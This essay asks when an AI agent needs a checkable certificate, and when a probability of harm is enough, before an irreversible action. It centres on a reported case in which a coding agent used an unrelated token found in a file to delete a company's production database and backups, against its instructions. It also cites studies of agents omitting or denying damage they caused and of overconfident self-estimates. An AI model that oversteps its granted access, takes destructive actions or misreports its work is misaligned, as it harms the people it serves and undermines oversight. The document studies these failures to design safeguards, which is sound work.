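# When an AI agent should demand a certificate before acting, and when it may act on probability

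## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, calling other companies' services and spending money, often with nobody watching each step. Some of these actions do irreparable damage, so whoever deploys an agent needs a rule for what evidence it must have before it acts. The strictest rules require a certificate, for instance a mathematical proof that the action cannot break a stated condition. Looser rules let the agent act when harm is improbable enough, or when a person approves. Strict rules block a lot of harmless work, but under a loose rule an agent will eventually cause a disaster. Choosing between them depends on how reliable each kind of evidence is and how hard it is to get.

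### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. It used the token to send Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, and within nine seconds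 the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume, were gone.

The newest copy Crane could then find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. After Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had got the data back, apparently in full.

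When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, the agent quoted an instruction never to guess and another never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Read literally, the second instruction covers only git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and not requests to a hosting company. But the agent's reply treated deleting a volume as a far worse breach of the same principle, and Crane would surely have wanted the instruction read that way.

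By its own account, the agent believed that deleting a staging volume through Railway's programming interface (its API) would affect only staging. The published record shows no evidence for this except that the task was a staging task. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes a request that lists every volume in a project and another that fetches the details of a volume in a particular environment. Either would have taken seconds, and the second would probably have exposed the mistake. The page also describes a request for making a backup, but a backup would not have helped here because Railway stored volume backups on the volume itself. The entry for deletion includes a warning that deletion permanently removes the volume and all its data.

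People make this mistake too. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), had reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same request. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, whereas a deletion made through the website's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour window, according to the company's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

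The agent's explanation of its own behavior deserves some suspicion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a language model produces such a confession from patterns in its training data and the conversation in front of it, and that agents tend to please the user. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) provide some evidence on how reliably agents report damage. They ran six small models through 9,468 trials on nine database systems. After doing damage, the agents failed to give a usable account of it at least one time in five, usually because they had used up their allotted turns. Of the reports they filed, at least 4% overlooked or denied the change. Those models are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and leaving out damage is a different fault from inventing a motive. Still, it is safer to rely on the command,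 the token and the documentation, and to treat the "belief" as the assumption under which the command would have made sense.

Kaya and colleagues compare the PocketOS case with two similar ones. An agent of the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's database in July 2025, and another deletion followed at the course provider DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. In July 2026 Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, described a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistaking a production database for a test one; the backups saved only part of the data. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's path wrong and wiped the user's home directory. These cases don't establish how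 often such failures happen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the evidence on prevalence sparse, and that evidence consists largely of incident reports, which people write when something has gone wrong.

### The four parts of a rule

An action-licensing rule says what evidence must be in hand before an agent may take a proposed action, and what happens if it is not. It has four parts:

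- the **proposed action**, such as deleting a particular volume;
- the **evidence** that counts for or against it;
- the **bar** that the evidence must reach;
- the **default action**, which is what the agent does when the evidence falls short: nothing, waiting, or asking someone.

PocketOS had two such rules. Railway's API applied the first: as Abdelwahab describes it, a caller authenticates, sends a request, and the request runs. The evidence was a token, the bar was that the token be valid, and the default was refusal. This rule worked as designed, but a token is evidence about who is asking, not about what the request will destroy. The second rule was the written instruction, at least on the broad reading. Its evidence was an explicit request from the user, and its default was to ask or to find a harmless fix. It would have prevented the deletion, but nothing enforced it. *From Control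 Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) gives much the same diagnosis: policies reportedly existed in text, but the agent could get at a token with broad powers, and one call could remove both the data and the backups.

The wording of a proposed action can affect whether a rule allows it. "Delete the staging volume" sounds harmless, but the description already misidentifies the volume. The agent has to apply the rule to the request that will actually run, including the volume's real identifier.

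The default action also needs a careful definition. Leaving a volume alone does almost no harm, but doing nothing in a car at speed is not a safe default, because the car continues in a straight line.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false permit is a harmful or unauthorised action that the rule lets through, as in PocketOS. A false block is a harmless, authorised action that the rule stops. False blocks are easy to forget because they rarely make the news. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) gives an example from a review of one development team. Two coding agents had issued commands to drop whole tables from production systems. These were temporary scratch tables that a developer had made shortly before and meant to rebuild. The developers had authorised the work and lost nothing, although the commands looked similar to the PocketOS case. A blanket ban on dropping production tables would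 have wrongly blocked both commands.

Any rule can reach zero false permits by blocking everything, so neither count means much without the other. Percentages can mislead too. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a rule stops 9 of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. That sounds excellent. It produces one false permit and about 100 false blocks, so more than nine in ten of the alarms are false, and a person who has to deal with each of them will soon stop reading closely. (The numbers are invented, but harmful actions are usually rare and the arithmetic punishes any rule in that position.)

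### What the evidence consists of

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated agent is 99% sure that each of a thousand volumes is disposable, roughly 990 of them should be. Calibration is harder to establish for probabilities near 0 or 1, which matter most for deletions. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparable cases without a single error. Even perfect calibration doesn't identify which volumes are unsafe to delete. If 99% of the volumes an agent proposes to delete are disposable, it can be perfectly calibrated by assigning 99% to every one, but the live database then gets the same probability as the rest and the agent gives no warning before deleting it.

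A specification states precisely what must hold or must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below one litre. The paper calls a specification a safety specification if every violation occurs by some finite point and nothing that happens later can undo it. "No deletion ever removes the last copy of live data" has this form, but "The agent should be careful with customer data" does not, because no one could say when the agent broke it.

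Applying a specification also requires a world model, a description of how actions change the world. The PocketOS agent's world model consisted of one false statement, that requests made for staging affect only staging.

A certificate is an object, such as a proof, that establishes a stated property of an action under stated assumptions and that a second party can check. An agent's statement that it has verified something, however confident, is not a certificate, because it contains nothing to check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a verifier that produces a proof certificate that an AI system satisfies a specification *relative to a world model*. They also accept a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation as a guarantee, so a certificate can be a proof that this probability is small.

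A proof that an action is safe relative to a world model can be valid even when the model is wrong. If the agent's false premise is an axiom of that model, the safety of deleting the staging volume follows in a single step. A proof checker would correctly accept that proof, and the deletion would still destroy the database. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) sets out conditions under which an accepted proof protects the system people actually use. Two of these conditions are that the checker accepts only genuine proofs and that the mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety.

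### A running example

We can compare the rules using one simplified case. An agent is about to delete a storage volume that it thinks is a disposable copy. Deleting a disposable copy would save 50 dollars in storage fees, but if the volume holds live data, deleting it would lose 500,000 dollars. Leaving the volume alone gains and loses nothing. Before deciding, the agent can look up which services use the volume or ask someone.

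The figures are made up, but they reflect the real case in that the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. At these stakes, an agent that simply weighs gains against losses should delete only if its chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 10,000. The example also treats the loss as final. PocketOS got its data back within days, but too late for the customers at the rental desks on Saturday. "Irreversible" therefore has to mean that nobody can undo the effects at acceptable cost in the time available.

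The simplest rule compares expected gain and loss directly, using a single probability. A conformal method sets its threshold from past cases with known answers, so that the error rate on new, similar cases stays below a chosen level. KnowNo, a robot planner from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), uses a conformal method to narrow a list of possible actions. It acts if only one option remains and otherwise asks for help.

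*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious about probabilities. It considers several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is true. Averaging their estimates of harm can obscure the true theory's estimate. Taking the highest estimate cannot understate the danger, provided the true theory is among them. In the running example, one alarming theory would be that staging and production share the volume.

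Proofs and shields start from a world model and a specification. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent attaches a proof to each request, and a small program checks it before anything runs. For a shield, designers compute in advance which actions are safe in which states, and the shield removes or replaces the others while the agent operates. Human approval needs only a person to review the action.

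| Rule | What must be in hand before the deletion | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A probability of live data so low that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss | The agent keeps the volume or looks for more evidence |
| Proof | A machine-checkable proof that live data survives in every case the world model allows | Nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason |
| Shield | An entry for this deletion among the actions already computed as safe in the present state | The shield removes the deletion or substitutes a safe action |
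| Conformal threshold | A set of possible labels for the volume, cut down by a threshold from past cases, that contains only "disposable" | The agent asks for help |
| Worst plausible theory | A probability of harm below the bar even under the most alarming theory the data leave plausible | The guardrail rejects the deletion |
| Human approval | A person's yes to this particular deletion | The agent waits or drops the plan |

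The rules in the table rely on different parties. If the expected-loss rule uses the agent's own probability, a guess that the agent reports as nearly certain will pass. A proof rule can leave out the agent's confidence, but it relies on whoever described what a deletion does. Approval relies on the approver paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure does not show that people approve carelessly, though Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex.

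All six rules also assume that the agent has no other way to carry out the action. The PocketOS agent had one, in an unrelated file. Ciliberto and colleagues address this by running the agent in a sealed environment whose only channel to the outside passes through the proof checker. Each of the other rules would need an equivalent safeguard for its bar to have any effect.

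## Acting when the expected loss is small enough

The expected-loss rule treats a dangerous deletion like any other gamble: the agent should take it if it pays on average. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is wrong, which here means that the volume holds live data. Let $G$ be the gain if the action is right and $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and count the default action, leaving the volume alone, as zero. Acting beats the default when

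$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With 50 dollars to gain and 500,000 to lose, the threshold is 50/500,050, or about 1 in 10,000. Only the ratio matters, so an agent risking 500 dollars to save 5 cents faces the same bar. (Counting the default as zero ignores its option value, the chance to delete the volume later with better information, which would push the threshold lower.)

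The idea comes from pattern recognition. A machine that sorts images into classes can make fewer mistakes if it declines the hard ones and leaves them to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for declining, and a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), states it in modern form. A correct label has a loss of 0, a mistake has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of $\lambda$, which is below one half. The machine should give its most probable label if the chance of error is no more than $\lambda$, and otherwise decline.

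The deletion problem is Chow's problem in different units. Compared with a correct deletion, leaving the volume alone is 50 dollars worse and a wrong deletion is 500,050 dollars worse. Dividing both by 500,050 gives a wrong deletion a loss of 1 and leaving the volume alone a loss of $\lambda = G/(G+L)$. Because this threshold depends only on the stakes, it is the same for a more capable agent, though that agent should meet it more often.

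### When a further check pays

So far the agent can only delete or hold back. Suppose it can also run a check that costs 5 dollars, catches 90% of errors and never stops a correct deletion. If the agent checks first and deletes only when the check finds nothing, the expected value in dollars is

$$50(1-p) - 0.1 \times 500{,}000\,p - 5 = 45 - 50{,}050\,p.$$

Deleting at once is worth $50 - 500{,}050\,p$. Deleting at once and checking first are worth the same at $p = 5/450{,}000$, or 1 in 90,000. Checking first stops being worthwhile at $p = 45/50{,}050$, or about 1 in 1,100.

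| Chance of live data | Delete at once | Check, then delete if clear | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.50 | 44.95 | Delete at once |
| 1 in 90,000 | 44.44 | 44.44 | Either |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 40 | Check first |
| 1 in 1,112 | −400 | 0 | Check first or leave alone |
| 1 in 500 | −950 | −55 | Leave alone |

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, deleting and holding back are equally good under the simple rule, and checking first gains 40 dollars after the cost of the check.

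Medicine has used the same three bands for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without further tests above the higher one. The agent's scale is reversed, because the agent acts when the danger is improbable.

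The middle band is wider when the test is more accurate. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both thresholds depend on how often the test errs in each direction. If the 5-dollar check also stopped one correct deletion in ten, the agent should use it only when the probability of live data is between 1 in 45,000 and about 1 in 1,250. A flawless check at the same price would be worth running until that probability reached 90%. The lookup that would probably have exposed the PocketOS agent's mistake took seconds, so a good check can matter far more than a precise initial estimate.

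An agent that could run several checks should choose among them by how much the results would affect its decision. Lin and colleagues describe this as a value-of-information rule, under which the agent asks the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty relevant to its choice, and only if that benefit outweighs the downsides of asking. If an agent would make the same decision no matter who created a volume, it shouldn't check who did.

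### Small risks add up

An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) give the general formula and warn that organisations often mistake a low error rate per action for a low overall risk.

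Someone defending the rule can accept a 63% chance of a disaster. The 10,000 deletions save about 500,000 dollars, which equals the expected loss from one disaster, because the agent is acting exactly at the threshold. With the check available, the agent would check every volume at that level of risk before deleting it. This cuts the chance of a disaster to about 10% and leaves the company about 400,000 dollars ahead on average.

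That answer is good enough for a company that can absorb a loss of 500,000 dollars. If the loss would bankrupt the company, 500,000 dollars is too low a value for $L$, because the company also loses everything it would have earned afterwards. It can use a larger $L$, or it can limit the total risk over the whole run. To keep the chance of any disaster in 10,000 actions below 1%, each action's risk has to stay below about 1 in a million.

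The 63% also assumes that the actions go wrong independently, but an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If all 10,000 deletions rest on one false belief, such as that staging and production never share a volume, many may go wrong together. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that the separate estimates alone don't determine the overall risk. Suppose an agent's task has two steps, and both succeed exactly when the same fair coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance of completing the task is 50%. If the second step succeeded on tails instead, the true chance would be zero, even though the estimate for each step would still be perfectly calibrated.

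The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses from each action, even when mistakes are correlated. The expected-loss rule therefore still applies, but an operator who cares about the chance of ruin also needs to know which actions share an assumption.

### Losses that are hard to price

The example assumes a loss of 500,000 dollars, but a real operator would have to put a dollar value on lost bookings, a possible lawsuit, and perhaps somebody's medical records. If the true loss is 5 million dollars, the threshold drops to 1 in 100,000. If the operator treats the loss as infinite, no probability above zero is low enough, so the agent never deletes anything.

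A rough upper bound on the loss is often enough. If the risk is 1 in a million, deleting the volume is worthwhile unless losing the data would cost more than about 50 million dollars. An operator who can't price the data may still be confident that it is worth less than that.

Another approach avoids putting a price on inaction. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that the cost of declining can be hard to define, for instance when it and the cost of an error come in different physical units. An operator can instead fix a tolerable average error among the cases the system accepts, and let it accept as many as possible within that limit. They prove that the best strategy is still a threshold on each case's risk, with a random choice for some borderline cases. (Conformal methods start from a tolerable error rate too.)

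The weakness of this approach is that it limits only the average risk. Suppose that out of 1,000 deletions, 990 have no risk and 10 have a risk of 1 in 100. The average risk is 1 in 10,000, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows all of them, even though each of the 10 risky deletions has an expected loss of about 4,950 dollars. For actions like these, the operator would do better to apply the limit to each one separately.

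A loss can also be vague because it mixes different kinds of harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) breaks expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far the harm spreads. It measures harm separately along several axes that the deployer defines, so the deployer doesn't have to decide how many dollars a leaked medical record is worth. But someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable on each axis, and a strict limit on leaks implies a judgement about how much useful work to give up to prevent one.

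### When the probability is wrong

Suppose the agent estimates the chance of live data at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. The estimate falls in the lowest band, so the agent deletes the volume without checking and loses 450 dollars on average. With the true figure, it would have left the volume alone. If the agent instead estimates 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100,000, it keeps a volume it should have deleted, which costs 45 dollars. At these stakes, underestimating the risk by a factor of 100 costs ten times as much as overestimating it by the same factor.

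Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that when the estimates contain errors, a single threshold may fail to produce the best decisions, whatever its value. Separate thresholds for each class can do at least as well, because they can correct for classes where the estimates are too high or too low. In a test on remote-sensing images of English farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the same rejection rate. The test somewhat overstates their advantage, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they used for scoring, which favours the more flexible rule. The theoretical point still applies to agents, so an agent that misjudges storage volumes more badly than log files should have a stricter threshold for volumes.

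The obvious defence is that the estimate is at fault, and any rule can fail if it relies on a false number. The three bands also tolerate quite large errors. An agent that estimates a risk of 1 in 50,000 when the true risk is 1 in 2,000 is off by a factor of 25, but it runs the check either way. The most expensive errors lead it to skip the check. An operator who distrusts the agent's estimates can prevent that by requiring a check before every deletion, which adds at most 5 dollars per deletion. This won't help if the true risk is above 1 in 1,100, because deletion is then too dangerous even when the check finds no problem.

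### How well agents know their own chances

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) came close to testing the expected-loss rule directly. The researchers offered language models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying 1 dollar for success and costing 1 dollar for failure. With equal stakes, a model should accept a contract when it thinks success is more likely than not. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

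The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, even when shown its earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made money mainly by learning to turn down about half the contracts, not by getting better at choosing among them. GPT 4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

Newer models were overconfident on harder work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks and had a second agent running on the same model estimate whether each finished solution was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be better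 calibrated.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, but the review cost more than twice as much. For GPT, a simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates cut the gap to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't make the estimates any better at separating good solutions from bad ones, and GPT's ordinary review ranked a successful solution above a failed one only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

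Training can improve an agent's estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In a simulated household, the gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent got better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It was less able to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task, which is closer to what a rule for individual actions requires.

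A model's internal activations may contain more information than its stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used activations to predict whether three small coding models had succeeded. Across nine combinations of model and task type, the best method ranked a success above a failure 70% to 84% of the time. Predictions based on the probabilities of the models' output words did so 45% to 70% of the time. In separate experiments on four models, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

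Good estimates don't help if the agent ignores them. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve frontier models questions that nobody could reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They answered in 6.5% of cases without a professional-looking panel of market indicators and 54% with one, though their stated probabilities barely changed. In a related test, a panel of invented numbers had almost the same effect as a real one.

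The 54% overstates the danger because it includes answers close to 50%, which amount to admitting ignorance. Counting only answers at least 15 percentage points away from 50% lowers the figure to 7.5%. Still, the step from estimate to action can fail on its own. One remedy is to have an ordinary program, instead of the model, compare the estimate with the threshold.

All of these experiments except Aggarwal's measure whether an agent will complete a task, not whether an action will do damage. An agent can fail to fix a bug without harming anything, or delete a database while fixing it. The success rates are also mostly between 20% and 70%, far from 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability $\mu$ occurs only about once in $1/\mu$ ordinary runs.

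Splitting the rare event into stages can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that keeps the runs closest to the event at each stage, resamples from them and multiplies the conditional probabilities. Four stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs a score for how close a run has come to disaster, but the same shortage of examples makes it hard to train a model to supply the ideal score. For a deletion at these stakes, an operator has better reason to rely on a check with a known catch rate than on the agent's own statement that the risk is 1 in 100,000.

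## Whether a certificate is more than a high probability

An agent that can prove a deletion safe seems to escape the problem of estimating tiny risks. But the proof rests on assumptions, and somebody still has to judge how likely those are to be true. If a proof is only a roundabout way of making harm improbable, an operator could set a single bar for the probability of harm and accept any evidence that reaches it. The argument for doing so, which we can call the reductive argument, has three premises:

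1. Every certificate depends on a world model, a specification and a checker, any of which may be wrong.
2. The agent has some credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, that all three are right.
3. With the stakes fixed, only the total probability of harm matters to the outcome.

It follows that a certificate matters only through its effect on that probability.

Suppose an operator is 99% sure that a proof's assumptions hold, and thinks a deletion has a 1 in 20 chance of destroying live data if they don't. The proof rules out harm when the assumptions hold, so the remaining risk is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. That is too high for the running example, where the expected-loss rule allows about 1 in 10,000. A deletion with no proof but a well-founded risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be 50 times safer.

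The first premise holds for a proof about a deletion, because some assumption has to connect the symbols in the proof with the disk. Mathematics looks like an exception, since a theorem about numbers needs no model of the world. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) notes in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that one mathematical statement can guarantee another by entailing it.

The credence in the second premise is hard to estimate, because it depends on which past cases the operator compares with this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses a court case that raised this reference class problem. Prosecutors used records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers arrested at the same airport to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and figures for toll collectors would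 presumably have given a very different answer. An assumption about Railway's storage could likewise be classed as a claim from a vendor's manual or as a guess by an agent, and those have different error rates. The operator can use a range of credences instead of one number, but if the range is wide, it may be unclear whether the proof or the estimate is safer.

### Lottery tickets and gatecrashers

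Several thought experiments challenge the third premise. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lottery tickets. One had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw is over, but its owner hasn't heard the result. The other had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and its owner has seen in a newspaper that the winning numbers don't match. Newspapers sometimes make mistakes, so suppose the chance that this ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that the newspaper reader knows the ticket lost, while the other owner knows only that it very probably did.

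Longer odds against a lottery ticket don't turn the belief that it will lose into knowledge. In Thomson's version, Alfred believes that Bert, who holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, will lose. Alfred has a 95% chance of being right, but he doesn't know that Bert will lose, and he wouldn't know it even if there were a million tickets. Alice believes Bertha will lose because the seller tore up Bertha's ticket stub and the draw uses the stubs. Thomson finds it much more plausible that Alice knows, because the fact she relies on causes Bertha to lose and so guarantees it.

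The philosopher L. J. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, posed the problem as a court case. A rodeo has 1,000 people seated, but only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The organisers sue one spectator for the admission money. The chance that this person didn't pay is 0.501, and a civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more probable than not. Cohen thinks it would be plainly unjust for the spectator to lose. The organisers could also sue all 1,000 people on the same evidence and collect admission money from each, although 499 had already paid.

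The number of mistakes doesn't explain the injustice of ruling against everyone. That policy seems absurd, but it gets 499 cases wrong, while ruling for everyone gets 501 wrong by letting off people who didn't pay.

Suppose a company has 10,000 storage volumes and knows that exactly one holds live data. One agent picks a volume at random and deletes it because the chance that it holds live data is only 1 in 10,000. Another looks up which services use its volume, finds none and deletes it. Allowing for errors in the lookup, the second agent's risk of deleting live data is also 1 in 10,000. The expected losses are equal, but an operator would probably object only to the random deletion.

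### What the odds leave out

Enoch and colleagues explain the lottery cases by what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the newspaper reader's ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers. The lottery's odds would have been the same whether the other ticket won or lost. A belief based on a lookup is sensitive in the same way as the newspaper reader's, but one based on the proportion of disposable volumes is not.

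This distinction doesn't match the one between certificates and probabilities. If a proof used the PocketOS agent's false assumption about staging as an axiom, the agent could produce it whether or not the volume held live data, so a belief based on that proof would be insensitive. A belief based on a quick lookup would be sensitive, even though the lookup proves nothing. A belief based on the proof would be sensitive only if something checked the proof's axioms against the actual system.

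Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, argues that sensitivity can't serve as a standard of proof. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Joe is one of the 100. Suppose he stole his television on impulse. If he hadn't stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and the evidence against him wouldn't exist. The evidence is therefore sensitive if Joe is guilty and insensitive if he is the one who paid, so a court would have to decide whether he was guilty before it could apply the test. A rule for when an agent may act can't use such a test either, because it has to work from the evidence the agent has.

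Smith's alternative is normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if the evidence being true and the claim false would need more explanation than both being true. If ticket 72 wins a 100-ticket lottery, its win needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win. If an eyewitness to an accident names the wrong bus company, there must be an explanation, such as a lie or a hallucination.

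A checked proof does well on this test. If a certified deletion destroys live data, an axiom was false, the specification left something out, or the checker had a bug. Engineers can look for the cause, and fixing it protects every later deletion that would have relied on the same mistake. If a randomly chosen volume turns out to be live, the only thing to fix is the practice of choosing at random.

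Requiring normic support may rule out too much evidence, however. Smith holds that a DNA match found by searching a database lacks normic support. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if Smith is right, virtually no other trial evidence has it either.

*Knowledge and Action*, by Hawthorne and Stanley, proposes that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. Suppose someone offers you one cent for a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a 5,000-dollar prize. You shouldn't reason that you will lose and might as well take the cent, because you don't know that you will lose. Expected value already rules out this sale, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. But if someone offers 5 dollars for a ticket worth 2, you should sell, and "I will lose" is still a bad reason for selling.

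Hawthorne and Stanley accept that expected utility determines what it is rational to do, and they allow known probabilities as reasons, so their view does not require a certificate for every action. An agent may delete a volume because the chance that it holds live data is 1 in a million, provided the agent knows that this is the chance. To use "this volume is disposable" as a reason, it must know that the volume is disposable.

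The distinction matters when plans change. In their example, someone who thinks rain is very likely takes an umbrella on a walk, while someone who believes it will rain cancels the walk. An agent that records a volume as "disposable" without recording the probability may later delete the volume's backups too, even though the original probability didn't justify that extra risk.

Hawthorne and Stanley also favour a framework in which anything a person knows has probability 1. Someone who knew that a proof's assumptions were true would then have no doubt left to include in the calculation. But an agent can mistake a confident error for knowledge. They answer that someone with every reason to think they know something has an excuse for acting on it, which may reduce the blame but doesn't bring back the lost data.

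### The probabilists' replies

Legal probabilists, who interpret standards of proof as probability thresholds, sometimes reject the intuition behind these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can point out that eyewitnesses are often unreliable and that statistical evidence should make verdicts more accurate. Few philosophers go this far, and Ross calls it "heretical" in recent philosophy to defend holding a bus company liable just because it owns most of the buses in town.

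Other probabilists accept the intuition and try to explain it. One suggestion is that when a case rests only on a statistic, the lack of other evidence is suspicious and should lower the probability of liability. This works well for storage volumes, because an agent that could have run a lookup and didn't gives its operator a reason for doubt, but it works badly for the rodeo, where no further evidence exists. Another suggestion is that a single witness could change the probability too drastically for us to rely on it. But the verdict seems no fairer even if we're guaranteed that no witness will ever appear.

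Enoch and colleagues give an account of sensitivity, but they side with the probabilists on what the law should value. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. System A convicts only on evidence of the right kind, such as sensitive evidence. System B has lower epistemic standards but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They choose B and call a preference for A a kind of fetishism. A company protecting its database has the same reason to prefer the rule under which it loses data less often, if the rules cost the same.

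Their practical objection to statistical evidence is that relying on it weakens the incentive to follow the rules. Suppose 98% of the people at a stadium are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure alone. John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he might as well not buy one. Similarly, an operator who permits deletions because nearly all volumes are disposable gives the agent's developers little reason to make it check a volume before deleting it.

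This objection is compatible with all three premises, which concern only a single action whose probability of harm is already fixed. The choice of rule can change that probability, because it affects which actions an agent proposes and how carefully it prepares them.

### Evidence from an agent nobody trusts

The second premise refers to the agent's credence, but the operator has to decide whether to rely on it. An agent may be justifiably 99.999% sure that a volume is disposable, yet the operator sees only a number. To use that number, the operator has to trust the agent's honesty and calibration, and coding agents have often been badly overconfident.

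A proof requires neither kind of trust. The operator runs the checker, and a sound checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. The model, specification and checker still have to be correct, so this advantage disappears if the agent can write or alter them.

Thomson describes a similar problem between people. Suppose Alfred tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose", and Bert throws away his tickets. Even if the tickets do lose, Bert can fairly complain when he learns that Alfred was relying only on the odds, because Bert already knew them. Thomson thinks that the duty to have a guarantee grows with what the listener could lose. Remembering putting cold chicken in the icebox this morning is normally enough for a speaker to say that it's there, but if a mistake would be terrible, the speaker should get up and look. A certificate offers more than Alfred's word could, because the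 listener can check it.

### Searching for a plan that passes

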